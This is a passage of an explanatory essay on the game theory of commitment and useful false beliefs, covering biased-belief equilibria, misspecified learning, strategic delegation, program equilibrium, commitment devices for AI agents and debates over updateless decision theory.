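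A biased-belief equilibrium consists of a rule and an action for each player that together meet two conditions. First, each player's action must be a best response to what that player perceives. Second, no player could get a higher true payoff from a different rule, once both players' actions had changed in response. The second condition represents a slow process in which newcomers copy the beliefs of successful people, so it doesn't require players to choose their rules deliberately.

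Heller and Winter's main definition adds two restrictions to rule out strange cases. First, a player may misjudge the size of a change in the opponent's behaviour but not its direction, so an increase never looks like a decrease. Second, when one player's rule changes, the opponent keeps acting as before unless it perceives a difference or has another reason to change.

Two firms with accurate beliefs do not form a biased-belief equilibrium. If firm 1 wrongly believed that firm 2 was producing nothing, it would produce 6. Firm 2 would respond by producing 3, and firm 1 would earn 18. These figures are the same as before, although firm 1's mistake is now about its rival rather than the market.

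Both firms can nevertheless produce 4. Suppose each is convinced that the other will produce 4 no matter what. Both are right, and neither could gain by becoming overconfident, since the other would ignore any sign of it. Heller and Winter prove that such stubborn beliefs can support any Nash equilibrium. Selection may therefore favour stubbornness without favouring false beliefs. They also prove that every game has an equilibrium in which one player is stubborn and the other has accurate beliefs. There, the stubborn player does as well as it could by committing first to any action that is a best response to something the other might do. Because so many outcomes are possible, the theory can't predict exactly how players will behave, but it makes sharper predictions about the direction of their errors.

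Wishful thinking is believing that the other player is acting more favourably than it really is. Heller and Winter find that this is the stable error in two large classes of games, except where a player is already at the limit of what it can do.

- When actions are *strategic substitutes*, a player wants to do less if the other does more. Outputs are an example. A wishful firm thinks that its rival is producing little, so it produces a lot. The rival then cuts back, which benefits the wishful firm.
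- When actions are *strategic complements*, a player wants to do more if the other does more. Prices are usually an example. A wishful firm thinks that its rival is charging a high price, so it sets a high price itself. The rival can then afford to charge more, which again benefits the wishful firm.

Heller and Winter give an example of two shops at opposite ends of a street. Customers are spread evenly along the street and buy from the shop where the price plus the cost of travel is lower. Travelling the whole street costs 1. If both shops have accurate beliefs about each other's price, each charges 1 and earns 0.5. If each shop instead believes that its rival charges 3 when the rival actually charges 2, each charges 2 and earns 1.

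An accurate shop that undercuts a wishful one would end up earning less than if it shared its rival's illusion, because the wishful shop's rule also exaggerates price cuts. By charging 1.5, the accurate shop would earn 1.125 if the other stayed at 2. But when the price falls from 2 to 1.5, the wishful shop perceives a fall from 3 to 2, and its best response to a price of 2 is to charge 1.5 as well. The accurate shop would undercut again, the wishful shop would match again, and they would end up at 1, earning 0.5 each.

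Wishful thinking raises the shops' combined profits in this example, but it lowers combined profits in the output game. Heller and Winter therefore predict that cooperation is easier to sustain in games with strategic complements. They cite experiments by Potters and Suetens (2009) in which people cooperated significantly more in such games. This fits the theory, but people could cooperate more for reasons unrelated to distorted beliefs.

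Pessimism is the stable error when one player tends to match what the other does and the other tends to compensate. Imagine two colleagues who both benefit when either works harder. Anna works harder when Ben does, but Ben works harder when Anna does less. If Anna underestimates Ben's effort, she does less and Ben makes up for it. If Ben underestimates Anna's effort, he does more and Anna follows. Each therefore gains by underestimating the other's effort. Heller and Winter give as examples markets in which one firm sets a price and the other sets a quantity, and some contests between a favourite and an underdog. They think such situations are less common, so they expect wishful thinking to be more common than pessimism.

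Selection on beliefs about the opponent does not change the outcome of a game if one player has a dominant action, which is strictly best whatever the other player does. That player's choice doesn't depend on its beliefs about the other, so the other cannot influence it by appearing confident. The other player can then do no better than respond accurately to the dominant action, and the outcome is an ordinary Nash equilibrium. In a prisoner's dilemma, for example, both players still defect. This result covers only mistakes about the opponent, because a player who misjudges the payoffs may not realise that the action is dominant.

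### Beliefs that fit the evidence

Firm 1 thinks the intercept is 15, so when the firms produce 9 in total, it expects a price of 6 but sees a price of 3. It could blame one bad week, but if this happened every week, any firm that paid attention would lower its estimate. As its estimate fell towards 12, the firms would return to producing 4 each. A firm that believes its rival produces nothing has the same problem, because it also expects a price of 6.

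This objection is especially hard to answer if firm 2 has to learn firm 1's belief from experience. Over repeated dealings, firm 2 might learn that firm 1 always produces a lot, but firm 1 would also see that the price is always lower than it expected. Heller and Winter suggest several reasons beliefs might survive such evidence, including partisan newspapers, ideology and narcissism, but they do not model the process.

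*Misspecified Learning and Evolutionary Stability* (He and Libgober, 2020) answers the objection. Its players learn from experience and update their beliefs correctly, but they interpret the evidence with a model of the world that leaves out the truth. They settle on whichever belief allowed by that model fits the evidence best.

In the two-firm market, each additional unit of output lowers the price by 1. Suppose firm 1 is convinced that each unit lowers the price by only 0.5, and uses the prices it sees to estimate the intercept. With a total output of 9 and a price of 3, it calculates an intercept of 3 + 0.5 × 9 = 7.5. If firm 2 produces 3, firm 1's best response under these beliefs is to produce 6, and firm 2's best response to 6 is 3. Firm 1 therefore earns 18 and sees the price of 3 that it expected.

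He and Libgober's formulas give the following outcomes for other beliefs about the effect of one more unit on the price.

| Firm 1 thinks one more unit lowers the price by | Intercept it infers | Firm 1's output | Firm 2's output | Price expected and seen | Firm 1's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 15.75 | 3 | 4.5 | 4.5 | 13.5 |
| 1 (correct) | 12 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 16 |
| 0.75 | 9.9 | 4.8 | 3.6 | 3.6 | 17.28 |
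| 0.5 | 7.5 | 6 | 3 | 3 | 18 |
| 0.25 | 4.5 | 8 | 2 | 2 | 16 |

On average, all of these firms see the price they expect, even the mistaken ones, whose two errors cancel out at the usual level of output. If output changed a lot, for example because a third firm entered the market, the price would not change by the amount the mistaken firms predicted. A firm with an open mind could then discover its mistake, but He and Libgober's firms cannot, because they never consider the correct figure. The advantage requires a model that rules out the truth. If a player's model includes the truth along with other possibilities, there is an equilibrium in which the player learns the truth and earns the same as everyone else.

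In another of their models, firm 1 has an "illusion of control". It thinks that the price depends only on its own output, x, and will be 6 − x/2. It therefore produces 6 and expects a price of 3, which again is what happens. The formula is also right for other outputs, as long as firm 2 makes its best response to each. For example, if firm 1 produced 4, so would firm 2, and the price would be 4, as predicted. Firm 1 is wrong about why the price moves, because it mistakes its rival's reactions for a law of the market. But it makes the same predictions as a well-informed firm that moves first, so it has little chance to notice its mistake.

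The ability to learn can make an error more advantageous. Someone who faces different situations may need a different commitment in each, which a single fixed belief can't provide. In an example from He and Libgober, players compete for a prize in two equally likely situations. Accurate players win with probability 0.3 in one situation and 0.4 in the other, averaging 0.35. No fixed belief averages more than 0.325 against them. A player with two illusions of control, who learns from results which one fits the current situation, wins with probability 0.3 and 0.5, averaging 0.4. *Evolutionarily Stable (Mis)specifications* (2020) describes a similar result for firms with private information about demand. Some of them misjudge how closely their rivals' information resembles their own, and so draw the wrong conclusions from prices. With a certain amount of uncertainty, no firms with a fixed misperception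 can establish themselves among accurate firms, but some firms that learn with this bias can.

Beliefs that depend on experience depend on who else is around. He and Libgober show this with an investment game. Each of two players invests 1 or 2 units. Each unit returns, on average, the total number of units both players invest, and the second unit costs 5.5. If both invest 1, each gets 2. If both invest 2, each gets 2.5. If only one invests 2, that player gets 0.5 and the other gets 3. Investing 1 is therefore a dominant action, like defecting in a prisoner's dilemma.

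Suppose some players wrongly believe that a fixed charge of 6 is taken off the return on each unit. Since their returns are still good, they conclude that the return rises steeply with total investment. It actually rises by 1 for each extra unit of total investment, but they estimate 3 if they usually see a total of 3, and 2.5 if they usually see a total of 4. Players who estimate 3 want to invest 2 with any partner, while those who estimate 2.5 want to invest 2 only with a partner who does the same. The table shows what each kind of player earns, assuming that they can recognise each other.

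| | When accurate players are common | When mistaken players are common |
|---|---|---|
| **Accurate player with accurate partner** | 2 | 2 |
| **Accurate player with mistaken partner** | 3 | 2 |
| **Mistaken player with accurate partner** | 0.5 | 2 |
| **Mistaken player with mistaken partner** | 2.5 | 2.5 |

Mistaken players do badly when they are rare, because they mostly see totals of 3, become too enthusiastic, and let accurate partners take advantage of them. When they are common, they mostly see totals of 4, save their larger investments for each other, and earn 2.5 while accurate players earn 2. Fixed beliefs could not produce this reversal. So an error may be unable to spread from a few people but hard to dislodge once most people share it. It would first have to become common in some other way.

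Accurate and mistaken players can also coexist. In the centipede game, two players take turns to continue or stop. Continuing increases the total they will share, but if the other player stops next, the player who continued gets less than they would have by stopping. Two accurate players reason backwards from the last turn, so the first player stops immediately. He and Libgober compare accurate players with players who expect an opponent to be equally likely to stop on every turn, and who therefore continue until the last one. The average payoffs below are for a ten-turn version in which each continuation adds 1 to the total and a player who continues loses 2 if the opponent stops next.

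| | Accurate opponent | Mistaken opponent |
|---|---|---|
| **Accurate player** | 0 | 5.5 |
| **Mistaken player** | 3 | 4.5 |

Accurate players earn more than mistaken players against mistaken opponents, but less against accurate ones. The two groups earn the same when 75% of the population is mistaken, and selection pushes the population back towards that mix. These figures assume that players continue for as long as their beliefs allow. He and Libgober also consider a more competitive version, in which a player gets nothing whenever the opponent stops. In that version, one player can gain only at the other's expense, and accurate players earn more whatever the mix.

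## The view that binding one's actions makes false beliefs unnecessary

The mistaken firms in the two-firm market profited because their rivals expected them to produce a lot. A rival would react the same way to a firm that saw the market accurately but had committed to producing a lot. This suggests a general reply to the case for false beliefs. Instead of holding a false belief, a player could commit to the action that the belief would have led it to take. If others can see the commitment as clearly as they would have seen the belief, they will respond the same way, and the player will receive the same true payoff while still knowing the facts.

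### A bet that makes refusal sensible

Schelling describes a buyer who would pay up to $20,000 for a house but wants to convince the seller that he won't go above $16,000. True claims are usually easier to prove than false ones, so Schelling advises making the claim true. If the buyer likes the house because it is near his business, he could move the business until the house was worth only $16,000 to him, but then he would gain nothing by buying it at that price. A better method is an enforceable bet with a third party, in which the buyer forfeits $5,000 if he pays more than $16,000. A price of $17,000 would then cost him $22,000 in total, so he would do better to refuse. A seller who sees the bet can take $16,000 or keep the house. If the seller takes the money, the buyer gains $4,000 and the bet costs him nothing.

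Schelling noticed that the third party receives nothing if the house sells for $16,000, so the seller can offer them a small sum to cancel the bet and threaten to accept $16,000 if they refuse. The bet would then only shift the bargaining from the buyer to the third party. The bet works better if the third party is hard to reach, or if the buyer bets with many people at once. Schelling also imagined firms that would specialise in holding such contracts and whose business would depend on never renegotiating them.

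An agent can serve the same purpose. If a board authorises its agent to pay $16,000 and cannot meet again for several months, the seller cannot persuade anyone to pay more. *Voluntary Commitments Lead to Efficiency* lists sales staff, lawyers and sports agents among the representatives people use strategically in this way.

### The same output without the error

Economists call this use of agents *strategic delegation*. In the two-firm market, where the price is 12 minus total output, a firm that overestimated the 12 by 3 produced 6 units and earned 18, against 16 for an accurate firm. Suppose instead that firm 1's owner hires a manager who knows the market perfectly, and offers a bonus of 3 for each unit sold on top of a reward for profit. If the firms produce x and y, the manager wants to maximise

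x(12 − x − y) + 3x = x(15 − x − y)

The right-hand side is what the mistaken firm thought its profit was. The manager therefore produces 6, firm 2's best response is to produce 3, and firm 1 earns a true profit of 18, even though no one holds a false belief.

The manager would make the same choice for a hundredth of the reward, so the owner doesn't need to pay the full bonus of 3 × 6 = 18, which would take the whole profit. The contract could instead pay 1% of the profit plus 0.03 per unit, a total of 0.36, and the owner could lower the manager's fixed salary by the same amount.

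In *Equilibrium Incentives in Oligopoly*, Fershtman and Judd (1987) analysed contracts that reward managers for a mixture of profit and sales revenue. A manager with an incentive to raise revenue gives less weight to production costs, and so sells more. The firms' owners write the contracts before they know demand or costs, but the managers learn both before they choose output. The owners therefore do better to offer an incentive than to order a fixed output, because the incentive lets the managers use what they know.

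When both firms commit, they lose profit just as two mistaken firms do. If both owners in the example offer bonuses, each settles on 2.4 per unit, which was also the stable error, and each earns 11.52 instead of 16. Fershtman and Judd find that when firms compete on price, owners instead pay managers to keep sales low, so that the managers set high prices and encourage rivals to do the same. Wishful thinking has the same effect on the two shops. Heller and Winter offer a second interpretation of their biased-belief model in which delegation replaces evolution.

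### Limiting the commitment to one decision

A commitment can apply to one decision without affecting others. Suppose a landlord asks firm 1 for a rent of 25 to stay in the market. The mistaken firm expects a price of 6 and a profit of 36, so it pays the rent, earns 18 before rent, and loses 7. The owner who has hired a manager on a bonus knows that the profit will be 18 and refuses. The false belief helps when the firm chooses its output but does harm when the firm decides what the business is worth. It could cause similar losses wherever the firm uses its estimate of demand, such as in borrowing or building a second factory.

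A commitment can also depend on what the other side does. *Program Equilibrium* (Tennenholtz, 2004) shows how much such commitments can achieve when each player submits a program to act on their behalf and a computer runs all the programs. The paper uses the mathematician John von Neumann's idea that a program is both a set of instructions and a file that other programs can read.

In Tennenholtz's example, two programmers each decide whether to share some disk space. Suppose each gets 2.5 if both share and 2 if neither does. If only one shares, that programmer gets 0.5 and the other gets 3. Each gets more by refusing, whatever the other does, so this is a prisoner's dilemma, and in the ordinary game neither shares. But both could submit a program that shares if the other program's text is identical to its own and otherwise refuses.

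If both do so, the texts match and each programmer gets 2.5. A programmer who submitted a different program would face a refusal and get at most 2. Neither can gain by switching, so the two programs form a program equilibrium, meaning a Nash equilibrium in the choice of programs.

No false belief about the other player's choice could produce this result, because defecting is better whatever the other player chooses. False beliefs about the payoffs can lead some players to cooperate. In He and Libgober's investment game, which has the same payoffs, players with such beliefs cooperated with each other once they had become common. But they could never get a player with accurate beliefs to cooperate, because that player would gain by defecting whatever they did. Tennenholtz's program gives even a selfish and perfectly informed opponent a reason to cooperate, because how it acts depends on the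 opponent's own program.

Tennenholtz extends the result to any game. A player's threat point is the lowest payoff the others can hold it to when it responds as well as it can. Programs can make any combination of strategies an equilibrium if it gives every player at least its threat point. Everyone submits the same program, which assigns each player its strategy and punishes any player whose program differs.

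In the game of Chicken described at the start, each driver's threat point is −1. The drivers could therefore submit programs that swerve if the other program is an exact copy and dare otherwise. Both would swerve and get −0.5, an outcome that ordinary drivers cannot sustain because each would rather dare if the other swerved. But an extra blank line in one program would make both dare and crash. Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer, in *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria*, call Tennenholtz's equilibria "very brittle". They study programs that simulate the opponent's program and respond to what it does, so two programs that act the same are treated the same. Such programs need a rule for stopping, or two of them would simulate each other for ever.

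### Devices for AI agents

Cooper and colleagues suggest that games between programs can model dealings between AI agents. Tennenholtz's test could work even for a neural network whose workings are obscure, because checking whether two files are identical doesn't require understanding them. An agent that relies on another's code also has to know that the code it has read is the code that will run. The other agent's developer could publish the code or let an auditor inspect it, but publishing a program doesn't prove that it is the one in use.

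Secure hardware could help show others which program an AI agent is running. Some chips can run a program in a protected area and sign a statement that identifies the program. Anyone relying on that statement has to trust the chip's manufacturer and the chip's resistance to tampering.

*Cooperative AI via Decentralized Commitment Devices* (Sun, Stephenson and colleagues, 2023) discusses smart contracts, which are programs on a blockchain that carry out their terms automatically. An agent might place a deposit in a smart contract that destroys the money if the agent pays more than a stated price. This would work like Schelling's bet, but without a third party for the seller to bribe.

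Sun and colleagues also consider cryptographic proofs that an agent ran the model it had promised to run. In 2023, such proofs could handle models the size of GPT-2, a 2019 language model that is tiny by current standards, but they multiplied running time by about 10 to 20. Most working systems instead relied on catching and penalising cheats. Penalties are a weak deterrent when a cheat can gain far more from one breach than it stands to lose, and Sun and colleagues mention incidents in which attackers exploited such an imbalance, causing losses of $20 million.

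They also worry about the people who operate these devices. On a blockchain, whoever orders the pending transactions can see what others have committed to, simulate the result, and insert a profitable transaction of their own just before or after. An intermediary who vouches for agents' models could take bribes to misreport them. An agent might also flood the network so that its rivals' commitments don't arrive. In experiments with learning agents that could offer each other contracts, one agent sometimes learned to propose terms that gave it nearly all the gains. Reliable commitment devices may therefore make agents compete harder to commit first.

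### Commitments that others cannot see or trust

The manager's bonus works only if firm 2 knows about it. If firm 2 cannot see the contract and produces 4, the manager's best response is to produce 5.5, which lowers firm 1's profit from 16 to 13.75. So the owner would not offer the bonus, and firm 2 has no reason to believe an owner who claims to have offered it. *Game-Playing Agents* (Katz, 1991) shows that hidden contracts cannot serve as commitments under certain conditions, including that the owner and the agent have the same preferences over income and effort. But Katz thinks these conditions are typically not met. Owners then include terms to motivate their agents or to share risk, and these terms may also commit the agents. A rival could take such terms into account without seeing the contract, because the owner has a reason other than commitment to include them.

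A visible contract can also fail if the parties can rewrite it in private. Once firm 2 has settled on 3 units, firm 1's most profitable output is 4.5, which would earn it 20.25 rather than 18. The owner and the manager could share the extra 2.25 by dropping the bonus. If firm 2 foresees this, it won't cut its output. A false belief avoids this problem, because a firm that really thinks the intercept is 15 also thinks that 6 units is its best response to 3, so it doesn't want to change its plans.

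A commitment can lose its value if others see it even slightly imperfectly. Bagwell (1995), in *Commitment and observability in games*, found that the advantage of moving first disappears when the second player observes the first player's move with even slight noise. Huck and Müller (1998), in *Perfect versus imperfect observability*, built a small game that shows why. A leader makes a bold or a modest choice, and a follower then yields or stands firm. The table shows the payoffs in German marks, with the leader's first.

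| | Follower yields | Follower stands firm |
|---|---|---|
| **Leader is bold** | 4.80, 2.40 | 1.60, 0.80 |
| **Leader is modest** | 6.40, 3.20 | 3.20, 4.80 |

If the follower sees the leader's choice clearly, the leader is bold, the follower yields, and the leader gets 4.80. Now suppose the follower instead receives a report of the choice that is wrong 1% of the time. A follower who is certain that the leader will be bold will treat a report of modesty as an error and yield whatever the report says. The leader could then get 6.40 by being modest, so the follower would be wrong to be certain. In the only equilibrium where neither player randomises, the leader is modest, the follower stands firm, and the leader gets 3.20, the same as with no report.

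In reply, van Damme and Hurkens (1997) pointed out in *Games with Imperfectly Observable Commitment* that Bagwell's conclusion depends on leaving out randomised strategies. This game has another equilibrium in which the leader is bold 99% of the time. A report of modesty is then equally likely to be true or false, and the follower yields to it about half the time. The leader's expected payoff is about 4.78. It falls to 4.60 if reports are wrong 10% of the time, so the value of commitment declines gradually as reports become less reliable. Güth, Kirchsteiger and Ritzberger (1996) prove a related result for games with more players in *Imperfectly Observable Commitments in n-Player Games*. In almost all such games, at least one of the outcomes that rational players could reach with perfect observation survives approximately when there is a little noise.

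Huck and Müller tested the competing predictions on students at Humboldt University. At each level of noise, 20 leaders played five rounds, each with a new follower. When reports were wrong 1% of the time, the number of bold leaders rose from 13 in the first round to 19 in the last. When reports were wrong 10% of the time, it rose from 7 to 14. These results support van Damme and Hurkens's prediction, at least for people who can practise and who learn after each round what the other player really did.

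Commitment can also lose its value if observing it is costly, as when AI agents would have to spend computing time studying each other's code. *The Fragility of Commitment* shows that in many standard games, even a small cost of observing the leader makes the outcome the same as if nobody could observe the leader. A follower who is sure of what they would see has no reason to look, so the leader is free to do something else. But commitment regains its value in models where players are not fully rational. Pelosse (2024), in *Sequential Contests When the Precision of Observation Is Endogenous*, lets the follower choose the precision of a costly signal and finds an equilibrium that fully preserves the value of commitment.

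A leader who wrongly believed that boldness was the best choice would not feel the temptation behind Bagwell's result. Such a leader would be bold even if the follower never observed the leader's move. The follower would still have to know that the leader held this belief.

### When no device is available

Prospect's *Virtue is a grace* discusses Schelling's example of a kidnapper who wants to release his victim but fears that the victim will go to the police. The victim would gladly promise to stay silent, but would have no reason to keep the promise once free, and no court would enforce it.

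The economist Robert Frank argued that emotions can solve problems of this kind. The kidnapper could safely release a victim if he could tell that the victim would feel unbearably guilty about breaking a promise. Frank (1987), in *If Homo Economicus Could Choose His Own Utility Function*, gives the example of blushing. A blush may give away a lie and embarrass the liar, but people who are known to blush are easier to trust. Frank later extended the argument to other emotions in his book *Passions Within Reason*. According to *The Emotional Moves of a Rational Actor* (Reed and DeScioli, 2017), his thesis in the book was that natural selection designed love, sympathy, jealousy and rage as internal commitment devices.

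Reed and DeScioli tested whether anger makes threats more believable. Online participants proposed how to split a dollar with a responder, who could accept the offer or destroy the whole dollar. Before making an offer, each participant saw a written demand and a short video of the responder, who was really an actress. When she demanded 70%, participants offered more on average if she looked angry than if her face was neutral. When she demanded 50%, her expression made no difference. People often reject offers below half anyway, so the threat behind that demand was believable without anger.

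The same researchers filmed people talking before a prisoner's dilemma. Those who smiled more were more likely to cooperate, but their partners were not reliably more likely to do so. The partners may have doubted that smiling was a sign of cooperation, or seen a chance to take advantage of someone who would cooperate.

*Credible Threats* (2025) criticises earlier work on threats, including Schelling's, for taking the power to commit for granted, and explains that power by anger and frustration. On this account, the threatener's beliefs help determine which threats are credible. False beliefs may therefore have a role, because a bargainer who expected a good deal has more reason to be frustrated by a bad one. Apart from this possibility, Frank's argument supports emotions and tastes rather than false beliefs, since the guilty victim and the angry seller can both see their situation accurately.

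### What decides between the two routes

A visible contract is worth at most 2 to firm 1, the difference between 18 and 16. If it costs more than that to write, publicise and enforce, the owner is better off without it. A firm that already held a false belief with the same effect would get the benefit free, but the belief would also make its other decisions worse, such as the one about the rent. Whether the contract or the false belief is better depends on how many other decisions rely on the belief.

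The burden of a commitment device falls partly on whoever enforces it. Fessler and Quintelier point out in *Suicide Bombers, Weddings, and Prison Tattoos* that people who help enforce someone else's commitment need a reason to take the trouble. Their example is savings clubs in which every member pays in at each meeting and one member takes the whole pool. Anyone who stops paying cheats the members whose turn has yet to come or who have already paid more than they will receive, so the members police one another.

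Fessler and Quintelier also distinguish objective commitments, which create outside penalties for changing course, from subjective ones, which rest on a person's feelings and values. They argue that objective commitments are more reliable signals. It is easier to check that a savings account has a penalty for early withdrawal than that its owner is determined to save. But an outside penalty helps only while nobody can waive it, whereas no other party can agree to cancel a person's sincere belief or fit of rage.

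Binding oneself and holding a false belief also differ in how easily a player can turn back. Suppose the seller of the house cannot accept less than $17,000. The buyer with the bet loses the house, although both sides would have gained from a sale at $18,000. An overconfident buyer could see the seller walk away, realise the mistake, and raise the offer. But a seller who could have accepted $16,000 might also walk away to get a higher offer from that buyer. A buyer who foresees losing the house this way can write an exception into the bet, for example by making it void if the seller proves that a lower price would leave a mortgage unpaid. The buyer must think of the exception in advance, and the third party must be able to check it.

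## The view that a well-designed agent never loses by learning

A buyer who bets that he won't pay more than $16,000 needs somebody to enforce the bet, because once the seller refuses that price he would rather pay more. Some decision theorists think an updateless agent could stick to its limit without a bet, because it would do whatever it would have wanted to commit to beforehand, even if it never had the chance to commit. If they are right, an agent can have the advantages that Schelling found in ignorance, and that others have found in false beliefs, while knowing as much as it likes.

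### Paying after the coin has landed

The usual example is counterfactual mugging, from Nesov's *Counterfactual Mugging* (2009). An honest being that reliably predicts people's choices tosses a fair coin. If the coin lands heads, the being asks Ruth for $100 and gives her nothing in return. If it lands tails, the being gives her $1,000, but only if it predicts she would have paid on heads. (Nesov's version has a prize of $10,000.) Ruth first hears about the arrangement after the coin has landed heads.

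| | Heads | Tails | Average before the toss |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Ruth would pay** | −$100 | $1,000 | $450 |
| **Ruth would refuse** | $0 | $0 | $0 |

Only the heads column seems to matter now, so an ordinary decision-maker keeps the $100. An updateless agent also knows that the coin landed heads, but it pays because it compares the two rows using its *prior*, the probabilities it had before the toss.

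*Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs* (2023) shows that this takes two changes to ordinary decision-making. The agent has to choose a rule for every situation it might meet, rather than a single action, and it has to make that choice using the probabilities it had before observing anything. Choosing a rule isn't enough by itself, because if Ruth compares rules after seeing heads and gives tails a probability of zero, the best rule still has her refuse.

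A card game in *Embedded Agency* (2019) has the same structure without the supernatural predictor. Alice draws a card that is equally likely to be high or low, and may show it to Bob. Bob then states the probability p that the card is high, and Alice loses p² dollars. Bob's payoff rewards accuracy, so he says what he believes. Showing a low card reduces Alice's loss to zero. But if she always shows low cards, Bob knows that a hidden card is high, so she loses $1 on every high card and 50 cents on average. If she never shows her card, Bob's best answer is 1/2, and she loses only 25 cents each time.

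An Alice who could not look at her card, and so left it face down, would also lose 25 cents. The updateless Alice gets the benefit of not looking even though she has looked. When her card is low, she gives up 25 cents to do better in the case where she drew a high card, though she knows she did not draw one.

### Is it rational to pay?

Philosophers were debating a closely related idea before 2009. In 1990, Edward McClennen compared several ways of handling a plan that one will later be tempted to abandon. Suppose Ruth had heard about the coin in advance. A *naive* chooser plans to pay and then doesn't. A *sophisticated* chooser foresees that she won't pay, so she doesn't plan to, and looks for a way to bind herself. Nesov suggests a contract that would cost her $1,000 if she refused to hand over the $100, and she should be willing to pay up to $450 for that contract. A *resolute* chooser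 adopts the plan and carries it out because it is her plan. McClennen argued that resolute choosers do better by their own standards because they don't have to pay for the contract.

One objection is that after heads Ruth would rather have the $100, and acting against that preference looks irrational. Parfit made a similar objection to Gauthier's view that it is rational to act on an advantageous disposition. By 1994, Gauthier had narrowed his view and thought an agent should carry out a plan only if doing so leaves the agent better off than never having adopted it. A farmer who got help with his harvest by promising to help in return should keep the promise, because he will still be better off than if he had never made it. But someone whose threat has failed should not carry it out, because doing so would leave them worse off than if they had never made it.

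By that test, Ruth should refuse after heads, because being a person who pays has only cost her money. Updateless agents make no such exception. This difference matters in bargaining, where the most valuable policies are often threats.

The decision theorist Abram Demski, in *coherent care*, rejects settling the argument by saying that one side is right about the best action and the other about the best policy. He thinks of an agent as many decisions that share a purpose, so he considers advice that sets those decisions against one another bad. Wei Dai, who proposed *updateless decision theory* in 2009, has said that he is unsure whether people should pay, but surer that they should build AI systems that do.

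### Daring with both eyes open

When B could see A's car in the game of Chicken, A knew that B would choose the best response to A's move, so A dared and B got −1. Now suppose A can predict B's entire policy, meaning what B would do after seeing A dare and after seeing A swerve. B has four policies to choose from.

| B's policy | A's best response | A's payoff | B's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do the opposite of A | Dare | 0 | −1 |
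| Always swerve | Dare | 0 | −1 |
| Copy A | Swerve | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| Always dare | Swerve | −1 | 0 |

An updateless B that expects such an opponent adopts the policy of daring whatever it sees, and gets its Stackelberg payoff even though A moves first. If A dared, B would crash and lose 10 instead of the 1 it would lose by swerving. But A foresees this and swerves, so B never has to crash. This makes Chicken an easier case than the mugging, in which Ruth loses $100 half the time.

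The same reasoning applies to the buyer who earned 0.3 on average by being only partly informed. A fully informed buyer who was known to refuse any price above 0.05 would do better. The seller would charge 0.05, because a higher price would mean no sale, and the buyer would gain about 0.45.

Updatelessness makes no difference when agents have nothing to observe. *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs* points out that in a game where each player makes one choice without seeing anything, that choice is already a complete policy. Two updateless drivers who cannot see each other still face the three equilibria described at the start and need some way to settle who yields.

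### The claim that nothing is dangerous to know

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI researcher who devised a related decision theory, argued in an online exchange in 2024 that updatelessness stops information from doing harm. Some people draw the opposite conclusion, that an updateless agent will avoid information in case it weakens its position. In Yudkowsky's view, the agent can safely learn anything, because it uses what it learns only to identify which branch of its plan it has reached. It then does what its earlier self would have wanted in that branch. The action may look bad to someone considering only that branch, but the agent doesn't judge its decisions that way.

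Good's theorem about free evidence helps show why this argument is strong. The theorem depends on an agent being able to ignore what it has learned, which an updateless B in Chicken can credibly do, though an ordinary B could not. A driver who can see can follow any policy open to a blind driver, so the best policy with sight is at least as good as the best policy without it, provided other drivers respond only to the policy.

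False beliefs become useless under the same condition, because an updateless driver can directly choose to do what a delusion would have made it do. An accurate prior already leads it to the best policy, so distorting the prior could only make its choice worse.

Yudkowsky allowed one exception, for an opponent who punishes the agent merely for knowing something. He regarded such an opponent as perverse, because punishing the agent would hurt the opponent and gain it nothing. But the exception seems wider than that. In the Copenhagen experiment, player A asked for more when B had looked at A's demand. This was reasonable rather than perverse, because A could see that B had looked but not what policy B was following, and had good reason to expect B to take what was left. A would treat an updateless B the same way if A mistook it for an ordinary one. In Chicken, A would then dare, and a B that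 always dares would get −10. Yudkowsky's claim therefore holds for agents whose policies others can read or guess correctly, but other agents can still lose by looking.

### Which facts should the policy depend on?

Yudkowsky was responding to Martín Soto, an AI safety researcher who had argued that updatelessness would not keep advanced AI systems out of conflict. Soto accepted the correction about avoiding information and said he had caricatured updateless agents by describing them as scared. He restated the problem as deciding, for each fact an agent might learn, whether its actions should depend on that fact. An agent whose actions depend on a fact can respond well to its circumstances, but others may be able to exploit the response. Ignoring the fact makes the agent harder to exploit but risks disaster. Soto argued that there is no general rule for which facts are safe to depend on,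 and that the agent has to judge this from its prior, before it learns them.

Chicken shows how much the best policy depends on the prior. Suppose B thinks that a fraction s of drivers dare no matter what, while the rest predict B's policy and respond to it. If B always dares, its expected payoff is −10s. If it does the opposite of what it sees the other driver do, it gets −1 against everybody. Always daring is therefore better only if s is below 0.1.

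Two updateless drivers who put s at one in twenty will both choose to dare, each expecting −0.5. When they meet, each is the kind of stubborn driver the other thought was rare, so each gets −10. Even if they see the crash coming, it doesn't help, because they chose policies that ignore what they see.

A driver could choose a more careful policy, such as daring unless a survey finds that more than a tenth of drivers are stubborn. This would work well if nobody knew about it, but other drivers who knew would gain by becoming stubborn or falsifying the survey.

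Soto also compared the problem to bargaining between people with different ideas of fairness. Each side may be willing to cooperate on terms it considers fair, but if each punishes anything less, they may end up punishing each other. He said he knew of no convincing argument that very capable agents would settle on compatible ideas of fairness.

Other participants in the discussion defended the stronger claim. One argued that an updateless agent can adopt any policy an ordinary learner would follow, if that policy looks best, so it should do at least as well as the learner. Soto agreed that it could choose such a policy, but said it would be judging policies by its prior and could not change its mind later about which way of learning was best. The agent is therefore guaranteed only to do well on average if its prior is right.

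The same participant suggested a way to deal with a driver, A, who has already committed to daring. B should dare just often enough to make the commitment a mistake. If both swerve, A gets −0.5. If A always dares and B dares with probability q, A gets −10q, which is worse than −0.5 once q is above one in twenty. At that point B expects about −1.45, somewhat worse than the −1 from giving in, but an A that foresees this policy has no reason to commit to daring.

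This policy is more attractive than always daring, because two drivers who follow it and consider swerving the fair outcome will never crash. Soto objected that A may have a different idea of the fair outcome and may punish B for departing from it. Here too, whether B's firmness persuades A or provokes it depends on what each believed at the start.

Yudkowsky has long suspected that sufficiently rational agents would find a way to avoid such waste. Soto thought this confidence might rest on a misleading comparison. As a program gets better at the board game Go, beating a human becomes easier, but beating a copy of itself does not. He expected bargaining to be more like playing against a copy, because smarter agents are better both at coordinating and at exploiting each other's attempts to coordinate.

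When another participant suggested that the problem came from game theory and not from updatelessness, Soto largely agreed, but added that practical measures might still make it small. Yudkowsky has a good answer to the charge that rational agents must fear knowledge, but his answer doesn't show that two such agents will reach an agreement.

### When the prior is the problem

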